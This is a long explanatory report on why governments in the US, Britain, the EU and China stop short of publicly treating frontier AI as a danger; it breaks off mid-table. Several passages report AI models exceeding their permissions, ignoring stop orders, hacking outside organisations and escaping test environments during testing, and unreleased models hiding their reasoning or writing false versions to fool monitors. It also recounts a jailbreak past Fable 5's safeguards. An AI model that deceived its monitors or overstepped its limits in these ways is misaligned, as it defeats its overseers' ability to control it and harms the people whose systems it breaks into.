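# Why governments do not publicly treat powerful AI as a danger

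## What would it mean for a government to treat an AI as a danger?

In 2026, several of the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), some of their staff and many scientists warned that the most capable AI systems were becoming dangerous. Most governments avoided saying so, even when they acted as if it were true. Explaining that difference requires first establishing which systems the warnings concern, and what a government says and does when it considers a technology dangerous.

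### The models and the dangers

The warnings concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology or operate a computer for a user. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organisation based in China, defines the frontier by capability alone, with no threshold for size or computing power, because the boundary moves as the technology does. The European Union (EU) regulates a similar group, which it calls models with systemic risk. According to CNA's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, defines these as models with very advanced computing capabilities that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

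The debate centers on three dangers. A model that finds and exploits flaws in software could break into the computers that banks, hospitals and power grids depend on. A model with expert knowledge of biology could help people make a pathogen when they would otherwise lack the skill. A model could also escape human control, meaning that it acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop or correct it.

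Developers, governments and outside bodies look for these dangers through evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might measure capability by giving the model a practice computer network to break into and recording how far it gets. They study behaviour by watching whether the model keeps to its permissions and stops when told to. In red teaming, testers try to get past the model's safeguards as an attacker would. The World Internet Conference reports that frontier models given explicit instructions and network access have carried out multi-step attacks on practice networks that had no active defences. In other tests, some models exceeded their permissions or ignored an order to stop. Such results hold for the conditions the testers set up. They do not show how often people will misuse a model, and testers can miss an ability that nobody thought to look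 for.

The other main source of evidence is AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits set for it. In July 2026, tests themselves produced incidents. The developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after its rival OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The evidence for catastrophic outcomes is thinner and comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement.

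### Belief, speech and action

What officials believe, say in public and do can differ, and people often confuse them when arguing about governments and AI. One listener may hear a minister's cheerful speech about growth and conclude that the ministry sees no danger, while another learns that the same ministry hires people to test models for help with bioweapons and concludes that it is privately terrified. Neither conclusion is reliable, because a worried minister may still prefer to talk about growth, and a state may test a model because it wants to use it or restrict one to keep it from a rival. Belief is the hardest of the three to establish, since outsiders mostly have to infer it from what officials say and do.

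China's government has talked about AI as a danger more than it has acted on it. President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes both, but finds that the country's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security faults, and address catastrophe to a lesser degree.

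The EU sounded both reassuring and alarmed when it presented its new enforcement team at the end of July 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, spoke of AI that people and businesses "can understand and trust". In an accompanying statement quoted by Associated Press, the Commission listed chemical, biological and nuclear incidents and loss of control among the risks that the rules cover.

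At least one government has put the danger in writing, but a sentence in a strategy paper doesn't commit anyone to anything. Governments have mostly not raised an official alarm, which is a public statement that a technology is dangerous, joined to a duty or power to act on it.

### The possible responses, from weakest to strongest

A government that suspects a danger has roughly six options, in rising order of how far they constrain the people who build the technology.

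1. Silence. The government makes no comment on the danger and takes no step against it.
2. Monitoring. Officials collect what others publish or report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a count of AI incidents and hazards in the media: about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The World Internet Conference cautions that changes in press coverage and in the method of counting can affect these totals.
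3. Testing. A public body runs evaluations of its own. Britain's AI Security Institute had drawn together results on more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, and in the United States a Commerce Department unit, CAISI, tests frontier models.
4. A duty to report. The law obliges developers to tell the state when something goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues compare the deadlines. The EU's code of practice allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.
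5. Restriction of a model. The state limits who may use a model, or takes it off the market. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
6. Emergency powers. The state acts under special legal authority, for a limited time, with measures that ordinary law would not allow.

Governments can skip steps, and they can take several without telling the public. Monitoring and testing are easy to do quietly, and they leave the developer free to carry on. A duty to report is the first step that legally burdens the developer, and restriction is the first that loses it customers. The upper steps are therefore better evidence of what officials believe, though still imperfect for the reasons already given.

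### How alarms work for disease and nuclear accidents

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. According to WHO's *Emergencies* (2019), the event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

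The process usually begins when a national government detects a suspicious outbreak. The government asks four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two is yes, it must notify the WHO. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that governments must report any case of smallpox, SARS or a new strain of influenza that passes between people, regardless of the answers. The WHO's Director-General then convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, hears its advice and decides alone whether to declare an emergency. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations to countries. These lapse after three months, so the committee has to meet at least that often to review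 them.

The WHO cannot compel a country to follow its recommendations. The system's strength is that a named official has to say yes or no, on criteria that governments agreed beforehand, and that the WHO publishes a statement from the committee after each meeting. The criteria still leave plenty of discretion. Mullen, Potter and colleagues examined the nine events that had come up for a possible declaration in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, and noted criticism that the committees' reasoning was opaque and at odds with the regulations.

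Countries rate the severity of nuclear events on a seven-level scale that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency developed in 1990. According to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, events at each level are about ten times as severe as those at the level below. The country where an event happens rates it voluntarily, based on its effects on people and the environment, on radiological barriers and control, and on the layers of protection meant to prevent an accident. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, according to the *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* page of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. The NRC has undertaken to send the IAEA a rating for any US event that is at level 2 or above or that attracts international interest.

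The nuclear scale is relevant to AI in two ways. An event that hurt nobody can still receive a rating if the measures meant to prevent an accident failed, and governments are supposed to speak early. According to an IAEA leaflet, delay leaves the public to piece the event together from the media and speculation, so a country may issue a provisional rating and correct it later. But the scale is only a communication tool. The IAEA states that nobody should use it to trigger an emergency response, so by the strict definition it is more a set of terms for use in alarms than an alarm itself.

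### Does AI have an equivalent?

The EU's "qualified alert" is the closest thing to a government treating an AI as a danger. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists may send an alert to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises developers of general-purpose models. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. Suspicion is a low bar, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also requires a majority of the panel, which may have up to 60 members, to vote for the alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request measures from the developer. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert.

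A qualified alert goes to the AI Office through a secure interface, not to the public, and the regulation's list of what the panel must publish does not mention alerts by name. The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026. By late November, its members had contributed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of their test environments, and were still deciding the scope of their first work on loss of control. The Commission's notice of 25 November, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, does not mention any alert.

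The EU's system is poorly suited to models that a developer trains and uses internally but has not released to the public. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the AI Act would not apply to a model in testing, but would apply if the model got out and affected the EU market.

The duties to report have a similar weakness. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's act and California's law in most cases require a report only after harm has occurred. If thieves copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), California would count the theft as a critical safety incident only once it had led to death, injury or property damage. A nuclear regulator, or a health ministry with a case of smallpox, would not wait for that. The researchers propose immediate international escalation whenever a model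 helps with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, its weights leak, or its developer loses control of it. They tested all eight of their criteria on ten incidents. Five reached the highest response and two a lower one. The criteria excluded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. It seems that nobody has yet written criteria for AI that governments could adopt without changes.

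AI also has severity scales, though none has the standing of the nuclear one. In China, September 2025 guidelines for companies that provide AI services sort AI security incidents into four levels. In research, the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also uses five levels, the fourth of which includes the loss of up to a million lives.

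International arrangements are weaker still. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, six had reasonably stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaigners urged EU leaders to support it. As of late 2026, nobody holds the position for AI that the WHO's Director-General holds for disease. Governments' silence about a frontier model may therefore not reflect any decision, whereas the Director-General's refusal to declare an emergency is a decision backed by a committee's published statement.

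### Five explanations

Five explanations could account for governments' public calm about powerful AI. They can all be true at once, and to different degrees for different governments, but each places the break at a different point between believing AI is dangerous, saying so and acting on it.

One explanation is that officials do not know what the most capable models can do, because the developers hold the information. Virkkunen gave this some support in November 2026. She told journalists in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents, but that Brussels lacked the overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

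If the explanation is secrecy, some officials know of the danger, but the information is classified, so the rest of the country can't find out. If the explanation is incentives, officials are free to speak but expect bad consequences, perhaps losing investment, falling behind a rival country, or being blamed for a false alarm.

Officials may accept the danger and intend to act, but slow government processes can still create a long response gap, the delay between a capability appearing and a rule or action that addresses it. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its powers to enforce the act against developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

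The remaining explanation is that governments have considered the danger and judged it small, or too uncertain to justify an alarm. This explanation deserves serious consideration because acting early also carries risks. Xavier's *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) discusses the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench poor measures, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. To outsiders, an official who had weighed both risks and chosen to wait would look much like one who had never considered the question.

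## What have governments said and done about powerful AI?

The gap between what governments said and what they did was widest in the United States, which has the world's most advanced models. In September 2026 President Donald Trump said he had no concern about AI causing human extinction, but three months earlier his administration had forced two AI models off the market. Britain's leaders now warn of the danger openly, but they have no law that lets them stop a model.

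### The American public line

Vice President JD Vance told governments at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future.

By September 2026 the warnings had become much louder. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Two days later a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, but he said he did worry about what would happen if the country failed to "win AI". Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that the White House declined to make its main AI policymakers available for questions.

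On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the US would lose the race to China if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI. On 14 September, Trump posted that the only control or "guardrails" AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

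Only Trump's answer about extinction denies the danger, though people often quote these remarks together. Johnson objected to haste. He thought Congress should handle AI as it had handled earlier technologies, and he wanted lawmakers to meet with the companies' executives. Someone who thought AI was quite dangerous could hold the same view.

Trump then told the United Nations on 22 September that people should call AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake, according to Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*. A week later he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". Researchers mostly use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, which many of them fear.

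His most cautious recent statement came on 19 November, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. In the same speech he rejected "globalist regulation" in any form, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports.

Lower levels of government describe the risks more plainly. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, is now called CAISSI. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, commits it to evaluating "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The US government therefore acknowledges in writing that AI could bring these dangers. Loss of control is not among the examples, and the unit's other duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary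 regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Congress has been more vocal than the White House. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said in September that warning bells were ringing louder than ever, and demanded a classified briefing. Republican senator Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing before release. On 29 September, Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would give a new safety board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority.

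### The testing agreements and the June order

The administration had begun to act in the spring. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that officials can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

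Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had done much to change the mood. It was so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to a small group of partners. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of such models before release. A week later Anthropic launched two products built on one underlying model. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to trusted partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public.

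Anthropic's model Fable 5 lasted three days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night and the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic refused, and at about 5:30 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

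Lutnick's letter used export controls, the rules on which technologies may leave the country. These rules can also treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including its own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

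The government's order was formally an export restriction, but in practice it recalled a commercial product. That puts it near the top of the scale of responses, which runs from silence to emergency powers. The response was also very fast, with about a day between Amazon's call and the takedown.

Lifting the controls took longer. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (letter quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99 percent of the time but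 also refuses more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing.

### Reasons stated and unstated

The government never published a full explanation. Six days after the order, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that the government had given no official account of it and that House members of both parties had written to Lutnick asking for one. The reasons that emerged came from a leaked letter, anonymous officials and a social media post.

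Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes a copy of Lutnick's letter, in which he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter contained no specific details of the concern. Officials told the company about the jailbreak only verbally.

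David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the fullest account on the record. He wrote on X that the administration had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, that Amodei had dismissed it as minor and refused to fix it, and that officials had then reluctantly acted. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained of the company's "recklessness". Another gave a different reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

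There may have been a further reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this when discussing the order with the company. The two sides were also already in dispute. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a security blacklist. Sacks denied any connection.

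The jailbreak was probably not very dangerous. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including a Chinese one, found the same flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing Anthropic.

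But the argument was about Fable's safeguards, and neither side thought the underlying model was harmless. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An official who accepted that description could reasonably worry about a small hole in the safeguards, since a larger one might follow. The order is therefore decent evidence that some officials believed the model was dangerous in the wrong hands, but not of how dangerous they thought it was, because the feud with Anthropic and the wish to keep the model from China could each have contributed to the decision.

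The secrecy may not mean much either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends private letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

The government next intervened with OpenAI, this time before the launch. Two White House offices asked the company to give its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first request of its kind to an American AI company. Its source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that they wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

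About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback on them. OpenAI's tests suggested that the danger was more limited than this caution implied. GPT-5.6 had found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but hadn't produced a working one, so OpenAI rated it below the "critical" level in its safety policy. OpenAI complied but said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default. CNA reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

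Trump's order of 2 June stated that it did not require companies to obtain a licence or clearance for new models, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. Critics reply that a company cannot realistically refuse a government request when it has just seen the government take down a rival's product. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes this case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme was really compulsory approval from the start.

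Lutnick's own words support the critics' case. When Fable 5 returned, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. An unnamed official had also told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

Unlike ordinary licensing, this process lacks written rules. A company that wants to run a nuclear plant can read the requirements and challenge a refusal. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, who described an "informal" regime with "no consistent rules". Critics fear that officials could use it to favour some companies and punish others. The legal basis is also doubtful. Export control experts told Reuters that the export rules do not cover remote use, which is how people normally use these models.

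The case for the interventions is that they were short and few. Both companies had their models in general release within about three weeks, and officials told Axios that they did not regard models below the level of Mythos as national security threats. Many critics do not object to the government having the power to intervene. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law. Officials can now act informally on a danger without describing it, but a public process would require them to say what they thought the danger was.

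Since the summer the administration has moved back towards trusting the companies. On 29 September Trump and a group of technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people." The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An independent committee to oversee the work is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump called the agreement morally binding.

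### Britain

Britain's government has come closest to raising the alarm in its public statements. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, and that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". He had just spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute had also briefed him on the growing risks in a letter, which the government published the same day. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his promises to create and chair a cabinet committee on AI, and to pursue an international agreement on human control when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

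His ministers had been moving in this direction since the autumn. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) names loss of control as a risk to essential services and announces work on how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Later that month the government promised the institute another £120 million, along with £100 million for a laboratory to detect and track biological threats, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

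Narayan's instruction has no legal force. A cross-party committee of MPs set out the problem on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI, and the institute is not a regulator. Developers let it test their models voluntarily. It cannot compel a developer to allow testing, or to act if the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees. The MPs list ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment or any duty to report incidents.

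A cybersecurity bill now before Parliament would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government is considering whether to use the same regime for AI incidents and near misses. That would help with the consequences of a dangerous model but would not by itself give ministers the power to keep one off the market.

Burnham was also talking about where AI is heading. He did not claim that any model already on sale was too dangerous to use.

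### The European Union and China

The EU put its concern into law two years before Burnham spoke. The preamble to the AI Act gives examples of "systemic risk", including easier weapons development, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems of control when a model does not follow human intentions. The act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The EU is unusual in giving frontier models an official label that includes the word "risk".

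A model gets the "systemic risk" label for being very capable, and a developer that follows the rules can still sell it freely. The Commission's only known steps against developers in 2026 were requests for information. European leaders also want an AI industry of their own. At the Paris summit where Vance spoke, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for investment in AI. Individual countries are building their own expertise, and Germany is setting up an AI security institute, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

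China's official documents describe loss of control in more startling terms than most Western ones. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, says AI could acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Between the two versions, President Xi Jinping called for early warning systems.

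Alongside these warnings, the Chinese government is promoting AI on a very large scale. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The framework, by contrast, is non-binding guidance.

The Chinese government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what those products may say, as the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, notes. But it built that system to control content, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could still pass the political checks. Trump and Xi have discussed AI and agreed that safeguards are necessary, iDNES.cz reported, but such a general agreement doesn't commit either of them to much.

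### How far the premise holds

Some governments have spoken publicly about the dangers of powerful AI. Britain's prime minister has called its course dangerous, EU law refers to the risk, and Chinese guidance describes machines seizing power. The US president has been much closer to silent on the dangers, though even he now concedes some "bad elements".

Governments are far more reluctant to say that a particular frontier model is dangerous. The nearest case is Lutnick's private letter of 12 June, in which he named two models and a threat. His department has spoken much more freely about foreign products. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models by name, and when its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek appeared in 2025, Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. He objected that the models were weak, insecure and made by a rival, not that they were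 too powerful. These statements show that the US government can issue public warnings about AI when it wants to.

None of the four governments has combined an official warning about powerful AI with action against the same danger. The United States acted in June without issuing a warning, while Britain issued one in November but had no power to act on it. EU law recognises the danger and provides powers to address it, but the EU has not yet applied both in a decision about a model. China has strong powers and has issued strong warnings, but the two mostly concern different problems.

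The June order also makes some explanations for official calm less convincing on their own. Slowness can't fully explain it in Washington, where officials took down a model about a day after hearing of a problem. Ignorance seems more plausible, because the government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon, even though it had helped to test the model before its release and, according to a person close to Anthropic, had approved it.

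## How much do governments know about the most capable models?

Governments know a fair amount about models that developers are about to sell, and much less about those that developers keep for their own use. By late 2026, customers could not buy the strongest models. Ignorance therefore partly explains why governments do not publicly treat powerful AI as a danger, but they could have ended much of that ignorance by requiring developers to tell them more.

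### What a government can learn, and when

US federal law does not require developers to announce that they are about to train a model. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed reporting requirements for the development of advanced models. Two years later, developers still had no federal duty to report on internal models or on incidents involving them, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien.

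A developer can use a new model for coding, research or tests long before anyone outside the company sees it. The main American rule for this stage is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The word "any" weakens this duty because, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out, a developer that assesses its models less thoroughly has less to send. The law also does not authorise the office to share the summaries.

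The US government gets most of its access to models shortly before release. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that these agreements allow testing in classified environments. The voluntary review that Trump set up in June also depends on a planned release, and Covino and his co-authors want the government to extend it to the moment a developer starts using a model internally. SB 53 requires a public report on a new model's risks when the developer "deploys" it. The law defines deploying as making the model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't count.

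The EU gets more detail at this stage. Before developers that follow its code of practice put a model on the EU market, they must send the AI Office a report on the model's design and abilities and explain why they consider the risks acceptable. They may not have to do this for a model that never goes on the market, so this check can miss such models too.

After release, anyone with an account can test a model, which is how Amazon's researchers found the hole in Fable 5's safeguards. But by then other people are already using the model.

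A developer that never plans to sell a model can avoid nearly all of these checks. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as "not intended for public release".

### The strongest models are unreleased

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some of these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote out a false version of it to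 satisfy the people and systems monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies permanently, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

In the replies Axios printed, neither company denied that its unreleased models were much stronger. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. Anthropic had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

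Anonymous employees can exaggerate, and outsiders can't check what these employees said about control. Their claims about ability are much easier to believe, because both companies have shown some of it in public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

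METR has examined Anthropic's unreleased models more systematically. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff studied internal data on training, computing power and test results, and interviewed employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It estimated, again with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research. The data covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

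Officials who relied on Anthropic's published documents would have got a different impression. The documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave the speed-up as 1.7 times. METR's figure on Anthropic's benchmark index was slightly higher, at 1.9, because, it said, it included unreleased models. More seriously, METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

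Readers cannot properly check METR's assessment because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. In its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

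Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from rivals, and so from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping it from governments, since officials can read a document in confidence.

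Even full access might not settle the matter. METR's researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

### The duties to report an incident

A government that can't see inside a developer can still require it to report when something goes wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all passed laws that do this. The US federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The table draws mainly on METR's (2026) comparison of the four regimes.

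| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | A yearly summary without names |
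| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same developers, for models with a link to New York | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority | Probably much as in California |
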